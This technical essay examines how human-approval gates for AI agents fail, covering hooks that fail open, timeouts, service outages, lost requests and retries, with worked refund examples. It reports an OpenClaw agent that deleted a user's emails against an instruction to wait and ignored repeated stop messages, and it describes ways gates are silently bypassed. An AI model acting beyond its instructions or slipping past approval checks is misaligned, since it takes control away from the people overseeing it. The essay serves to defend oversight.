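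A refusal can also get lost when the script works correctly. In *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, another Cursor user reported that when many fast hooks ran at once, Cursor sometimes captured only part of their output, or none of it. Those hooks had exited with 0, and Cursor ran commands they had refused.

An update can change which answers count as valid. One user's Cursor hook returned `null`, JSON's empty value, to raise no objection. According to *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, this worked until about version 3.4.17, when Cursor began to treat `null` as invalid and blocked the action. Tests of how a gate handles bad answers are therefore worth repeating after each update.

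### An approval request as returned data

OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework use neither a special exception nor a separate script. In OpenAI's SDK, the developer marks the refund tool as needing approval. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the SDK checks for a recorded decision when the model calls the tool. If it finds a refusal, it returns a message to the model that the tool cannot run. If it finds no decision, it creates an approval request for the reviewer and interrupts the run before any refund is paid.

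The application receives the saved state and a list of pending requests, and must approve or reject each request before resuming the run. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes nearly the same sequence. A run that needs approval ends with a response containing the request, and the caller passes the decision to a new run.

The run ends normally, so an over-broad handler around it has no pause exception to swallow. If the application ignores the list, the refund does not happen, but it may still be lost because nobody has asked the manager. Microsoft reminds developers to check for requests after every run until each one has a decision.

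The risk moves to the code that asks the manager. Microsoft's Python example contains the line `user_approval = True`, with a comment telling developers to replace it with real input. Suppose the shop's developer keeps the placeholder and adds the real question below it:

```
1   approved = True
2   try:
3       approved = ask_manager(request)
4   except Exception:
5       log("could not reach the manager")
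6   send_decision(request, approved)
```

If line 3 fails, `approved` keeps the value from line 1, and line 6 sends an approval that nobody gave. Setting `approved` to `False` on line 1 would turn the error into a refusal. It would be better to send nothing and leave the request pending, because a refusal is final and the manager might still want to approve.

The rule that decides which calls need approval can also fail. In OpenAI's toolkit, this rule can be a function, such as one that asks for approval only above $500. OpenAI doesn't specify in its guide what happens by default if that function raises an error, so developers need to test it. Microsoft's example uses a fixed setting, "always_require", so there is nothing to compute. The shop could also use fixed settings by splitting refunds between two tools, one that rejects any amount above $500 and never needs approval, and one for larger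 refunds that always does.

The table compares what each design does if the developer changes no settings.

| Design | Failure | Default outcome | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `interrupt()` | A broad handler catches the pause | Refund lost or paid, depending on the code after the handler | Move the pause out of the try block |
| LangGraph `interrupt()` | The answer has the wrong type | The code receives it unchecked | Declare a type that LangGraph validates |
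| Claude Code command hook | Crash with code 1, missing script, timeout or invalid JSON | Continues to the permission rules, except for some hooks on Windows | Set `onFailure` to "block" |
| Claude Code HTTP hook | Failed connection, error status, timeout or invalid reply | Continues to the permission rules | Set `onFailure` to "block" |
| Agent SDK function | Exception or invalid return value | Continues to the permission rules | Set `onFailure` to "block" |
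| Agent SDK function | Timeout | Blocked | Already blocks |
| Cursor hook | Crash, timeout or invalid JSON | Runs | Set `failClosed` to true |
| OpenAI and Microsoft approval requests | The application never answers the request | Does not run | Already holds the action |

### Why a failed hook usually lets the action through

Failed hooks probably don't block by default because most hooks are not gates. Cursor's list of uses starts with running code formatters and collecting usage statistics, and Anthropic's introductory guide begins with a hook that shows a desktop notification. A typo in a notification script is little reason to stop all of the agent's work until someone fixes it. For some events, blocking wouldn't help. When an agent is about to finish, a blocking hook sends it back to work, but the agent cannot repair a hook that won't run, so Anthropic exempts these events from `onFailure`.

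That argument does not apply to an enforcement hook. The action a notification script reports on doesn't depend on the script succeeding, but when the refund script fails, nobody knows whether the refund is allowed. Anthropic applies this reasoning to hooks that control switching between models, where a timeout blocks the switch because "a hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch". In its SDK guide, Anthropic also advises that a hook that sends a web notification after a tool call should catch its own errors, while a guard should let them propagate.

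The scaffold cannot determine from a script alone whether a hook that runs before an action, such as a payment, records the action or guards it, so any single default will be wrong for some hooks. If a notification script blocks by mistake, work stops and someone investigates, but if a guard is mistakenly left on the non-blocking default, everything appears normal until the guard fails, and possibly long afterwards. This is a good reason to require an explicit failure setting for every hook that runs before an action, although neither Claude Code nor Cursor does so. Blocking can also cause problems: *Agent Shell hard-locks* describes how a fault inside Cursor combined with a fail-closed hook to shut a user's agent out of its command line.

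A fail-closed setting has no effect if the scaffold never runs the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user of Cursor's command-line program on Windows reported setting `failClosed` on hooks meant to keep the agent out of a private folder. The program ran none of them, and the agent read the files. Anthropic's Agent SDK guards against one form of this problem. If a developer asks for blocking on failure but the session has not registered the hooks, the SDK reports an error at startup and sends nothing to the model.

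A hook is exposed to this problem because the action can proceed whenever the hook doesn't veto it. The shop can instead make the payment function itself check for an approval. OpenAI similarly recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Before contacting the payment provider, the function would load the stored approval and check that the customer, account and amount match the payment. If the approval is missing or the lookup raises an exception, the function stops before making the payment, unless a handler inside it catches the exception and continues.

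## When no decision arrives

When the payment function finds no stored approval and holds the $4,000 refund, someone has to work out why the approval is missing. The finance manager may be on holiday, the approval service may be down, or the scaffold may have lost the request, so that nobody knows there is anything to approve. The payment function cannot distinguish these cases, yet each needs a different response. The shop can wait, refuse the refund, escalate to another person, use a substitute approver or let the refund proceed, but some of these options only work for some causes.

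### The reviewer is away or overloaded

By default, LangGraph waits indefinitely for a decision, so the customer may never get an answer. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts or escalation paths as a common mistake, because agents stall when reviewers are unavailable.

The way an agent waits can also end its session. AWS's AgentCore Runtime, a service that hosts agents, regularly checks that each session still responds. If the agent's code blocks while it waits for a reviewer, it can't answer those checks, and the runtime ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS tells developers to run the wait in a separate thread or use asynchronous code.

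With a deadline, the code has to handle one more outcome, which is easy to forget. Cloudflare's basic expense example waits up to seven days and then does roughly this:

```
1   approval = wait_for_approval(timeout = "7 days")
2   log("Approved by: " + name_if_any(approval))
3   process(expense)
```

Line 3 runs even if `approval` is empty. A separate timeout example on the same page checks for an empty approval and raises an error if it finds one, which suggests that a timeout produces an empty value. If so, the basic example processes the expense after a week without a decision. If the waiting function raises an exception instead, the example stops safely. A developer who copies the basic example should set the timeout to a few seconds to find out which happens.

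Escalation makes it less likely that a request reaches its deadline unanswered. Cloudflare's sample code schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, each of which first checks that the workflow is still waiting. Both only write a line to the log, so the developer has to add the code that messages someone. AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back to a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". If a manager and a deputy each miss 10% of requests independently, only 1% go unanswered, but that figure doesn't hold when both are away for the same reason, such as a company holiday.

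A deputy also helps with overload, but a longer deadline does not. Suppose 60 large refund requests arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 50, oldest first. The queue grows by ten a day, and after 35 days it holds 350 requests, a week of work. From then on, about ten requests expire every day, and customers who get an answer wait about a week. Extending the deadline to 14 days would only double that wait. The shop has to add reviewers or send them fewer requests. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue and filtering out actions that violate policy before they reach a person.

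Refusing a request when it times out is usually the cautious choice, but that depends on what the request was for. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a Cursor user described how they asked the agent to work in plan mode, in which it draws up a plan first, and then turned to another task. The agent later stated that the user had rejected plan mode. According to a reply in the thread, requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds, and if Cursor is not the active window, the agent receives a message that the user rejected the switch. The automatic refusal removed a precaution the user had requested and put a false statement in the agent's history. A gate should record an expired request as expired, so that neither the model nor a later auditor mistakes the lack of a response for a decision.

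A substitute approver can be a fixed rule or another model. Google's coding agent Jules has a second agent that critiques and refines every plan that needs no human intervention. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. That is evidence of better plans, but it does not measure how often the critic stops a plan that a person would have refused, which is the figure needed to evaluate an approval gate. The shop should also decide in advance which actions a substitute may approve, and record the substitute's name with each decision, so that the first guarantee does not depend on who happens to be available.

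Some products treat silence as consent. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, as published in July 2026, states that if the user navigates away, Jules will eventually approve its own plan on a timer, "so there is no need to babysit". In the same month, Cognition's *Interactive Planning* stated that the coding agent Devin waited thirty seconds for feedback by default before proceeding. Users could change that setting or click "Wait for my approval".

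For a coding plan this can be reasonable. Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, so a bad plan probably wastes some time and computing. For a payment, the same rule would treat every undelivered message as an approval. A timer that starts when the scaffold sends the notification runs out whether the manager read the message and had no objection or the mail server dropped it. Under the definitions used here, an action that proceeds on silence is not gated. AWS more accurately calls this arrangement "notify." It uses that tier for medium-risk actions, which go ahead while operators stay informed, and reserves "approve" for actions that need an explicit yes.

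| Product or example | What happens if nobody answers | When |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Keeps waiting | No limit |
| Cloudflare's expense examples | Reminder, escalation, then timeout | 4 hours, 24 hours, 7 days |
| Cursor's mode switch | Agent receives a rejection | 15 seconds |
| Devin's plan, July 2026 | Proceeds | 30 seconds |
| Jules's plan, July 2026 | Proceeds | After an unstated time |

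### The approval service is down

An absent manager delays only the requests assigned to them, while an outage of the approval service delays every request, including those a reviewer is ready to answer. Escalating to a deputy through the same service won't help, since the deputy can't open the page either. The shop needs another channel, such as a phone call, and a way to record the decision with the reviewer's identity and the exact refund.

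OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, has a setting called `askFallback` that determines what happens when a command needs approval but no approval interface is reachable. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in its June 2026 version, lists three values for it. "Deny" blocks the command, "allowlist" runs it only if the user has already put it on a list of permitted commands, and "full" runs it. The default is "deny".

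An outage can also make a request expire before anyone can answer it. If the refund request has been open for six days and 22 hours when the service fails, a three-hour outage takes it past the limit, even if the manager had planned to answer that afternoon. A fair rule extends every open deadline by the length of the outage.

At 2,000 requests a day, a six-hour outage leaves a backlog of 500 when the service recovers. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, and tired reviewers may start approving requests without reading them. The shop can sort the backlog by urgency and withdraw requests that no longer matter.

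Applications also must not treat the end of an outage as an approval. If a separate system makes the decisions, LangChain advises developers to treat the resume signal as notice that the operator is back, and to look up the decision in that system. If the decision is still pending, the run should pause again.

### Counting the cost of failing open and failing closed

Suppose a retailer's agents propose 2,000 gated actions a day and the approval service is unavailable 0.5% of the time. All figures in this example are made up. If requests arrive evenly, outages affect ten actions a day. Suppose also that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, each harmful action costs $20,000, and holding any action until the service recovers costs $50.

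If 1% of actions are harmful and each harmful action costs $20,000, releasing an action without review costs $200 on average. At ten actions a day, failing open costs $2,000 a day, while failing closed costs $500, or $50 per action. The two cost the same when 0.25% of actions are harmful, because releasing an action then also costs $50 on average.

This comparison assumes the reviewers would have caught every harmful action. If they catch only one in five, holding an action for review prevents an average loss of $40 but still costs $50, so releasing it is slightly cheaper. In that case, the retailer should probably improve its reviews before deciding how to handle outages.

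The calculation also needs the share of actions that are harmful during outages, which may be far above the everyday average. For example, a bug could make an agent propose hundreds of wrong refunds, overloading the approval service. The service would then be down when reviewers have the most to catch. The outage would also affect more than ten actions a day, because it would fall in the busiest minutes.

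The table varies the made-up figures. In the second row, a retailer with safer agents would rationally fail open. In the third row, harmful actions are five times as common during outages for the same retailer, so failing closed is cheaper.

| Situation | Harmful share during outages | Average loss if released | Cost if held | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | $200 | $50 | Hold |
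| Safer agents, outages at random times | 0.1% | $20 | $50 | Release |
| Safer agents, outages during unusual activity | 0.5% | $100 | $50 | Hold |
| Original example, but delay is dangerous | 1% | $200 | $1,000 | Release |

Daily averages also don't show how outages cluster. A service that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If those hours all come in one outage, it affects some 3,650 actions. Failing open would then release about 37 harmful ones and lose roughly $730,000. Failing closed would cost $182,500 at $50 per action, but the true figure could be higher, because a customer who waits two days will probably be angrier than one who waits ten minutes. A single rule for all 2,000 actions is unlikely to be the cheapest, so a retailer can estimate both costs separately for short and long outages and for each type of action.

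### How Kubernetes and web browsers chose

The same choice arises in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Its operators can set up admission webhooks, which are separate web services that can accept or reject requests to create, change or delete something in the cluster. The `failurePolicy` setting determines what Kubernetes does if a webhook times out or returns an error. `Ignore` lets the request through, and `Fail` rejects it.

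According to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*, the default changed from "Ignore" to "Fail" in the first stable version of the webhook interface, which arrived in Kubernetes 1.16. Version 1.22 removed the old beta interface. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes 1.22 deprecated APIs* adds that the default timeout fell from 30 seconds to ten. If an operator relied on both defaults, a webhook that took 20 seconds to reply worked under the old interface. Under the new one, it times out and Kubernetes rejects the request.

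The UK's Ministry of Justice (2020) reported an incident in which a system that failed closed stopped teams from opening new services to users. A software update had added a validating webhook to the component that routes outside traffic to programs in the ministry's cluster. A new copy of that component then failed to start because the ministry had reached a resource limit at its cloud provider. Kubernetes couldn't reach the webhook, so it refused every request to create a routing rule. The ministry took three hours and 17 minutes to resolve the incident and described the webhook as a single point of failure.

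A webhook can even block its own repair. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes one that rejects any new program without a certain label, which the webhook's own program lacks. When the machine it runs on fails, Kubernetes tries to start the webhook elsewhere, and the webhook rejects its own replacement. Two webhooks that check each other can also get stuck if both go down. Kubernetes recommends excluding a webhook's own part of the cluster from its checks. An agent that maintains servers needs the same exclusion if restarting the approval service is one of its gated actions.

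Although the default is to fail closed, Kubernetes advises operators to let mutating webhooks fail open and to check the final result with a validating control. A shop can split its approval gate the same way. If the service that adds a fraud score to each approval request is down, the request can go to the manager without the score, but the payment function still pays only if it finds an approval.

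Web browsers, by contrast, for years accepted a website's certificate when they couldn't find out whether it had been revoked, a policy known as soft-fail. A certificate helps a browser verify that it has reached the right site, and the authority that issued it can revoke it early, for example after someone steals the site's key. Browsers checked for this by asking the authority during the connection. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why they didn't require an answer. Public Wi-Fi networks often block all traffic until the user signs in, including traffic to the authority, so requiring an answer would have broken the sign-in page. An outage at one authority could also have made many websites unreachable.

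The post nevertheless compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Someone who can intercept a connection can usually block the check too, so the check tends to fail when it is needed. This is an extreme case of the table's third row. A soft-fail check can succeed 99% of the time and still offer almost no protection if nearly all the danger is in the other 1%.

Chrome's developers planned to drop live checks and send browsers a list of important revocations in advance. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a fuller version for Firefox. Since Firefox 137, the desktop browser has kept a compressed list of all known revocations, which it updates every 12 hours by downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. According to Mozilla, Chrome's list contains about 1% of revocations. Mozilla then announced that Firefox 142 would stop making live checks for the most basic type of certificate.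 Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reported that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt had turned off its live checking service, mainly to protect users' privacy.

With a local list, the browser can still check for revocations during an outage at the authority instead of accepting or rejecting blindly, but a new revocation may take half a day to reach the user. An approval gate can copy only part of this design. The shop can't download the manager's decision on a refund that nobody has proposed yet, but it can keep a local copy of its general rules. During an outage, the payment server might pay refunds of up to $500 under those rules and hold the $4,000 one. This is a degraded mode with a known limit, much like OpenClaw's "allowlist" setting. The copied rules need a maximum age, or the server could keep applying last year's limits.

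### When stopping is dangerous

Holding an action until a decision arrives is safe only if the delay does no harm. When a machine fails or a data centre loses power, Kubernetes marks the affected programs as unavailable so that traffic moves elsewhere. Those updates may trigger webhooks. If the webhooks are overloaded or have gone down with the machine, traffic keeps flowing to programs that cannot respond. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises operators to exclude operations that respond to unavoidable incidents from webhooks.

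One agent manages the shop's servers and has to ask before it moves traffic to a backup data centre. If the approval service runs in the data centre that just failed, a fail-closed gate blocks the move and keeps the whole shop offline. Failing open is the better choice for this action, because the last row of the cost table applies and a wrong move to the backup may be easy to reverse.

The shop can exempt a few emergency actions from the gate during an outage without letting the entire gate fail open. It can list those actions beforehand, when people have time to think, limit how often each may run without a decision, and require a person to examine every use afterwards. An agent that asks to delete the backup during the same outage should still have to wait for a decision.

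Pausing in the middle of a job can also be dangerous. If an agent shuts down the old database and then asks whether it may start the new one, an unanswered request leaves no database running. Developers can avoid this by having the agent request approval for the whole change before it shuts anything down.

### The request or the instruction is lost

If the scaffold has lost the approval request, waiting won't help because the reviewer never received it. Escalation timers may be lost too, and a substitute approver would have nothing to review. Proceeding without approval would break the first guarantee. The remaining options are to close the request as abandoned or create a new one, but a person or program must first notice the loss.

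LangGraph keeps the state of each run in a checkpointer, and LangChain advises using a durable one in production, such as one backed by a database. If the checkpointer holds state only in memory, a restart erases every pending refund without producing an error. An approval can also fail to reach the waiting run. If the approval page sends the manager's answer under a new run identifier, LangGraph starts a new run with empty state while the original continues to wait.

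A request can also exist without appearing on anyone's screen. In Cloudflare's example, the workflow that waits for approval sends a progress message, and the agent uses it to add an entry to a separate list that the approval page displays. If the message gets lost, the page shows "No pending approvals" while the workflow waits. The example's reminder code would still find the request because it reads the workflow's status. Developers can regularly check that every waiting run has one entry in a reviewer's queue and that every gated tool call without a result has an open request.

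A lost instruction is harder to detect than a lost record. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until told, but the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the conversation, in which Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes while the agent ran more deletion commands. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

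Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary. The summary omitted the instruction to wait. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported the incident for Fortune and added that the same procedure had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Goldman's report relies on Yue's post, so the evidence for what went wrong is one well-informed person's account of their own agent. That account does not explain why the stop messages had no effect.

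If the account is right, this workflow had no approval gate covering the deletions, so no gate failed. "Don't action until I tell you to" was text in the model's input, and only the model's tendency to follow it prevented a deletion. Once that text disappeared, the scaffold had no rule to enforce. Compaction had succeeded as far as the scaffold could detect, so this was also not a case of failing open after a reported error.

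A setting in the scaffold is stored outside the conversation, so the model's summary cannot drop it. OpenClaw's June 2026 documentation describes approval rules stored in a file on the computer that runs the commands. With the `ask` setting on "always", the user has to approve every command, even if an earlier approval was meant to be permanent. According to the screenshot, the agent deleted the emails by running commands of this general type, so a working gate would have held those commands for approval regardless of what the summary contained. Developers can still put the instruction in the prompt, where it may stop the model from proposing deletions. However, weeks of success in a small inbox are no evidence that the instruction will still work once a conversation is long enough to be compacted.

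### Answers that arrive too late

The third guarantee rules out paying on an approval that arrives after the deadline. A program can enforce this by checking the deadline and saving the answer in a single database operation:

```
UPDATE requests
SET status = 'approved'
WHERE id = 81
  AND status = 'pending'
  AND expires_at > now();
```

The database changes the status only if request 81 is still pending and its deadline has not passed. The approval counts if the update changes one row; if it changes none, the answer came too late or someone had already decided. The job that marks requests as expired also checks that they are still pending, so a nearly simultaneous approval and expiry cannot both succeed. If a program instead reads the status and then writes the answer in a separate operation, the request can expire in between.

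The approval page also has to tell the manager that the answer had no effect. Otherwise the manager will assume that the customer has the money. If the refund is still justified, the agent can create a new request. (Automatic timeouts can also produce duplicate requests, which is a problem of retries.)

An approval can arrive on time and still become stale before the payment runs. Suppose the manager approves on the second day, but the payment provider is down until the sixth, and in the meantime the customer's bank reverses the original charge. The stored approval still matches the tool, customer and amount exactly, so the first guarantee holds, but paying now would give the customer $4,000 twice. The shop can reduce this risk by making approvals expire, perhaps after 24 hours, but can't remove it, because a bank can reverse a charge within an hour.

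A more direct protection is to store the facts the manager relied on, such as the amount already refunded and the status of the order, and check them again just before the payment. If one has changed in a way that matters, the scaffold closes the old request and creates a new one with the current facts. LangChain's advice to re-read prices, stock and policy has the same purpose. For purchases, the agent can also include a maximum price in the arguments. If the manager approves one replacement machine for at most $3,000 and the price rises to $3,400, the approval clearly no longer covers the purchase. Without the maximum, it would be unclear whether it did.

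OpenClaw protects approved commands from some changes of this kind. It saves the exact command, the folder it will run in and, where possible, the program file. For a script, it also tries to identify the one file that will run, and it refuses to run the command if that file changes after approval. If it can't identify exactly one file, it won't issue the approval. OpenClaw describes this as a best effort, since a script can load other files the check doesn't cover. The check also can't show whether deleting a folder is still a good idea after someone has put new work there.

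The payment function should also read the agent's current permissions each time it runs. If the shop withdraws the agent's access to the refund tool while a request is pending, a run that resumes from saved state may still carry the old permission. The manager's authority may also end between the approval and the payment. The shop could honour the earlier decision if the manager only changed jobs, but it should probably ask someone else if the shop removed the authority because of bad approvals.

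Even after the payment function carefully checks the order, the customer's bank could reverse the charge before the provider receives the refund. Only the provider can close this gap, by comparing the refund with the remaining balance when it pays. If the provider offers this comparison, the shop should use it.

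## When the action or the request is retried

Software often retries a task when a payment times out or a service returns an error. This works well if the fault was brief, but in an approval gate it can also send a refused refund back to the manager or pay an approved one twice. Resuming a run carries similar risks, because many scaffolds rerun some of the agent's code to resume.

### Seventy retry bugs

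*If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) examines 70 retry bugs in open-source Java systems such as HBase, Hadoop and Elasticsearch, and presents Wasabi, a testing tool built using the results. The researchers searched the projects' bug trackers for words such as "retry" and "resubmit", and kept valid bugs from April 2018 to November 2023 that had a fix or a finished patch. The projects' developers had rated 80% of the bugs "major" or worse.

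The causes divide almost evenly among whether to retry (36%), when and how often to retry (33%), and how to carry out the retry (31%).

| Decision | What went wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | Retried an error that would not go away | 9 |
| Whether to retry | Gave up on a temporary error | 8 |
| Whether to retry | Had no retry, or had it switched off | 8 |
| When and how often | Wrong or missing limit on attempts | 13 |
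| When and how often | No delay between attempts | 10 |
| How | Did not properly undo the failed attempt's changes | 12 |
| How | Lost track of which attempt was which | 8 |
| How | Other | 2 |

It can be hard to know which errors are temporary. Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, has 74 error codes, and its developers left one temporary error off the list of those to retry. A library that HBase relies on began to return a new temporary error, and for more than a year HBase did not retry when it received that error.

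Limits on attempts can also fail. One HDFS program stopped retrying only when the number of attempts exactly equalled the configured maximum, so a negative maximum made it retry forever. The same mistake in an approval gate could send the manager the same request until someone intervened. Limits also multiply when several layers retry. If the payment library, the refund tool and the scaffold each make up to four attempts, one refund can lead to 64 calls.

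Only about 55% of the bugs involved a simple loop. In another 25%, the software put the failed task back in a queue, and in 20% it used a state machine, which moves a task through named stages and repeats the current stage after an error. Searching a gate's code for loops could therefore miss many of its retries. For example, the refund function may contain no sign that a queue in another file will rerun it.

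The sample leaves out bugs whose reports used other words or were too unclear to understand. It also can't show how often retries go wrong, because it contains only the ones that did. None of the cases described here involved an approval gate, so the shop examples are inferences about what the same mistakes would do there.

### When a refusal looks like a failure

One of Hadoop's file clients retried failed connections but correctly gave up at once if the user lacked permission. In some parts of Hadoop, however, code wrapped the permission error in a more general exception, so the client treated it as temporary and tried again. The developers fixed this by checking the original error inside the wrapper.

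The shop's refund code could make the same mistake with a refusal:

```
1   for attempt in range(4):
2       try:
3           return request_refund(order, 4000)
4       except RefundRefused:
5           return "Refund refused"
6       except Exception:
7           sleep(60)
```

Lines 4 and 5 handle a refusal properly. But if a library between this loop and the gate converts every exception into a general `ToolError`, a refusal skips line 4 and reaches line 6, and the loop requests the manager's approval again a minute later.

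A toolkit's default settings can have a similar effect. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes a retry policy that developers can attach to a node, LangGraph's term for one unit of an agent's code. By default, it retries the node after any exception except those derived from twelve standard Python types, with a separate rule for web errors. LangGraph will therefore retry the node after a refusal if the shop's developer derives `RefundRefused` directly from `Exception`, but not if they derive it from `RuntimeError`, which is one of the twelve.

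Whether the manager has to answer again depends on how the node requests approval. If it uses `interrupt()`, the rerun will probably receive the stored refusal and fail in the same way. If it calls an approval service that opens a new request each time, the manager has to refuse again. The pause itself does not trigger a retry, because LangGraph does not apply retry policies to the pause exception.

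A task queue can also retry a job that a person has refused. In Hive, a data warehouse system, the program that ran queued tasks treated a cancelled task as a failed one and put it back in the queue. The fix was to check whether the task had been shut down before queuing it again. If the manager's refusal stops a refund job by raising an exception, a queue with the same bug would restart the job and create another approval request.

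A refusal, like a cancellation, has to reach every attempt that might still act. Sethi (2024), in *Improving Task-Resilience Mechanisms in Software Systems*, classified 156 cancellation bugs in 13 systems. In 24 of them the cancellation never reached the task, and in another 22 a timing problem delayed it or made it go astray. In one Spark bug, a task checked for cancellation only before each round of work, then waited for new work to arrive. If none came, the task never detected the cancellation. If the shop has three attempts at one refund in its queue and a refusal reaches only one of them, the other two can still trigger another approval request to the manager.

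### How repeated requests wear down a refusal

Suppose the manager wrongly approves 2% of the refunds that should be refused. If every refusal leads to a new request, a bad refund stays unpaid only if the manager refuses it every time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the manager approves it at least once in *n* requests is 1 - 0.98^*n*.

| Requests for the same bad refund | Chance of a wrong approval |
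|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If the manager misjudges the same 2% of refunds every time, asking again leaves the chance at 2%. A manager who recognises the request may also examine it more carefully the second time. But someone who receives the same request ten times may take it for a technical problem and approve it to stop the requests. If the rate of wrong approvals starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each request, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten requests is 49%. The decisions are most likely to be independent when each request goes to a different reviewer who can't see the earlier refusals.

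Reviewers can also get repeated requests after they approve an action. LangChain lets developers wrap each tool call in layers of code, such as an approval gate and a layer that retries failed calls. If the gate handles calls one at a time and the developer lists the retry layer first, the reviewer gets a new request on every retry. When the manager approves the $4,000 refund and the payment service times out, an identical request appears. The manager may reasonably assume that the first approval got lost and approve again, although the payment may already have gone through.

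### Resuming runs the code again

When LangGraph resumes a run, it restarts the whole node that paused. LangChain explains that the runtime keeps the reviewer's answers in a list and matches them to questions strictly by position, so the first `interrupt()` call in the node receives the first answer, and so on.

Suppose the shop can also send the customer a free cleaning kit, and one node handles both decisions:

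```
1   def settle_complaint(order):
2       if kits_in_stock() > 0:
3           if interrupt("Send a free cleaning kit?") == "approve":
4               send_kit(order)
5       if interrupt("Refund $4,000?") == "approve":
6           pay(order, 4000)
```

On the first run, the shop has kits in stock, so line 3 pauses. The manager approves the kit, and LangGraph stores "approve" as the first answer and restarts the function. By then the stock service has gone down, and an error handler inside `kits_in_stock()` returns 0, so the function skips lines 3 and 4. Line 5 is now the first `interrupt()` call, so it receives the stored "approve", and line 6 pays the $4,000 refund without anyone having asked the manager about it.

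Even when every service works, the function sends two kits on one approval. The second run sends the kit on line 4 and pauses on line 5. When the manager answers, the third run starts from the top, line 3 returns the stored approval again, and line 4 sends a second kit.

LangChain tells developers to keep `interrupt()` calls in the same order and never to skip one conditionally. Actions that can't safely be repeated belong after the pause or in a separate node. The shop can send the kit in one node and issue the refund in another, so that each node has one `interrupt()` call and the kit's node finishes before the refund's node pauses. If the agent crashes after sending the kit but before that node finishes, it could still send a second kit.

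Anthony, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, described a team that ran into this behaviour because its nodes contained work that was meant to run once before a person checked it. A forum reply called the rerun "the contract" and said that LangGraph has no supported way for a node to detect that it is resuming. An internal flag exists, but it is also set when a retry policy reruns the node.

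The reply suggested splitting the node or saving a marker in the run's state to show that the work was done. But LangGraph saves a node's state changes only after the node finishes, so a marker written by the paused node would be missing on the rerun unless the developer stored it elsewhere, such as in a separate database.

The rule that decides which actions need approval can change as well. LangChain's approval layer lets developers supply this rule as a function, and the layer runs the function again on resume. If the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs and the layer ignores the reviewer's answer, "even a reject". Suppose the shop requires approval above a limit stored in a settings file, and someone raises that limit from $500 to $5,000 while the request is open. The manager refuses the $4,000 refund, but the customer gets it anyway when the run resumes. The rule has to give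 the same result for the same call, so it should not read a setting that can change during the wait.

### Answers matched by identifier

Matching by position can also fail outside the agent's code. By default, LangChain's approval layer puts all gated calls from one model response into a single request and expects the decisions in the same order. If the shop's approval page sorts refunds by amount and returns the decisions in that order, LangChain will apply some of them to the wrong refunds.

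A newer mode gives every call its own identifier, and LangChain plans to make it the default. In this mode, if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools twice. LangChain advises developers to validate all the answers first or send them one at a time.

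Strands Agents' *Interrupts* describes another design that matches answers by identifier. In the cleaning-kit example, an answer tied to the kit's identifier could not have approved the refund. The design also keeps the results of tools that finished before the pause, so only the remaining tools run when the agent resumes.

This depends on every request having a different identifier. AbhinaavRamesh, in *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, reported that three parallel tool calls in LangGraph produced requests with the same identifier. LangGraph had calculated it from the calls' place in the run, which all three shared. The three answers were reduced to one entry, so only one tool could resume. LangGraph's maintainers had not yet confirmed the bug report.

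Spark had a similar problem with retries. It divides a large computation into stages and restarts a stage if the first attempt stops responding. But the first attempt could still be running, and both attempts recorded their progress under the same stage number, which corrupted the record and caused jobs to get stuck.

A gate could apply an approval to the wrong attempt. Suppose the model proposes a $4,000 refund in the first attempt, which then hangs. The scaffold starts a second attempt, and this time the model adds shipping costs and proposes $4,400. If both attempts have the identifier "refund for order 1182", the manager's approval of $4,000 could release the larger payment.

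### The payment goes through but the reply is lost

Even with the right approval, a retry can pay twice. Suppose the payment always goes through, but the reply gets lost 2% of the time, and the scaffold makes up to three retries when it receives no reply. It sends the first payment for every approval, a second for 2% of approvals, a third for 0.04% and a fourth for 0.0008%. The average number of payments per approval is

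1 + 0.02 + 0.02² + 0.02³ ≈ 1.0204.

If replies get lost independently, the shop makes about 204 extra payments for every 10,000 approved refunds. If a network fault drops every reply for ten minutes and all the attempts fall within that time, the scaffold pays each refund four times, and the customer with the broken espresso machine receives $16,000.

Turning retries off doesn't solve the problem either. The scaffold can't distinguish a lost reply from a lost request, so without retries some customers would never get their money.

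A scaffold that checks the payment provider's list of refunds, and pays only if this one is missing, can still pay twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that when a refund is missing from the list, the first payment may have failed for good, may still be in progress, or may have gone through without yet appearing. Paying again is harmless only if the first payment failed for good.

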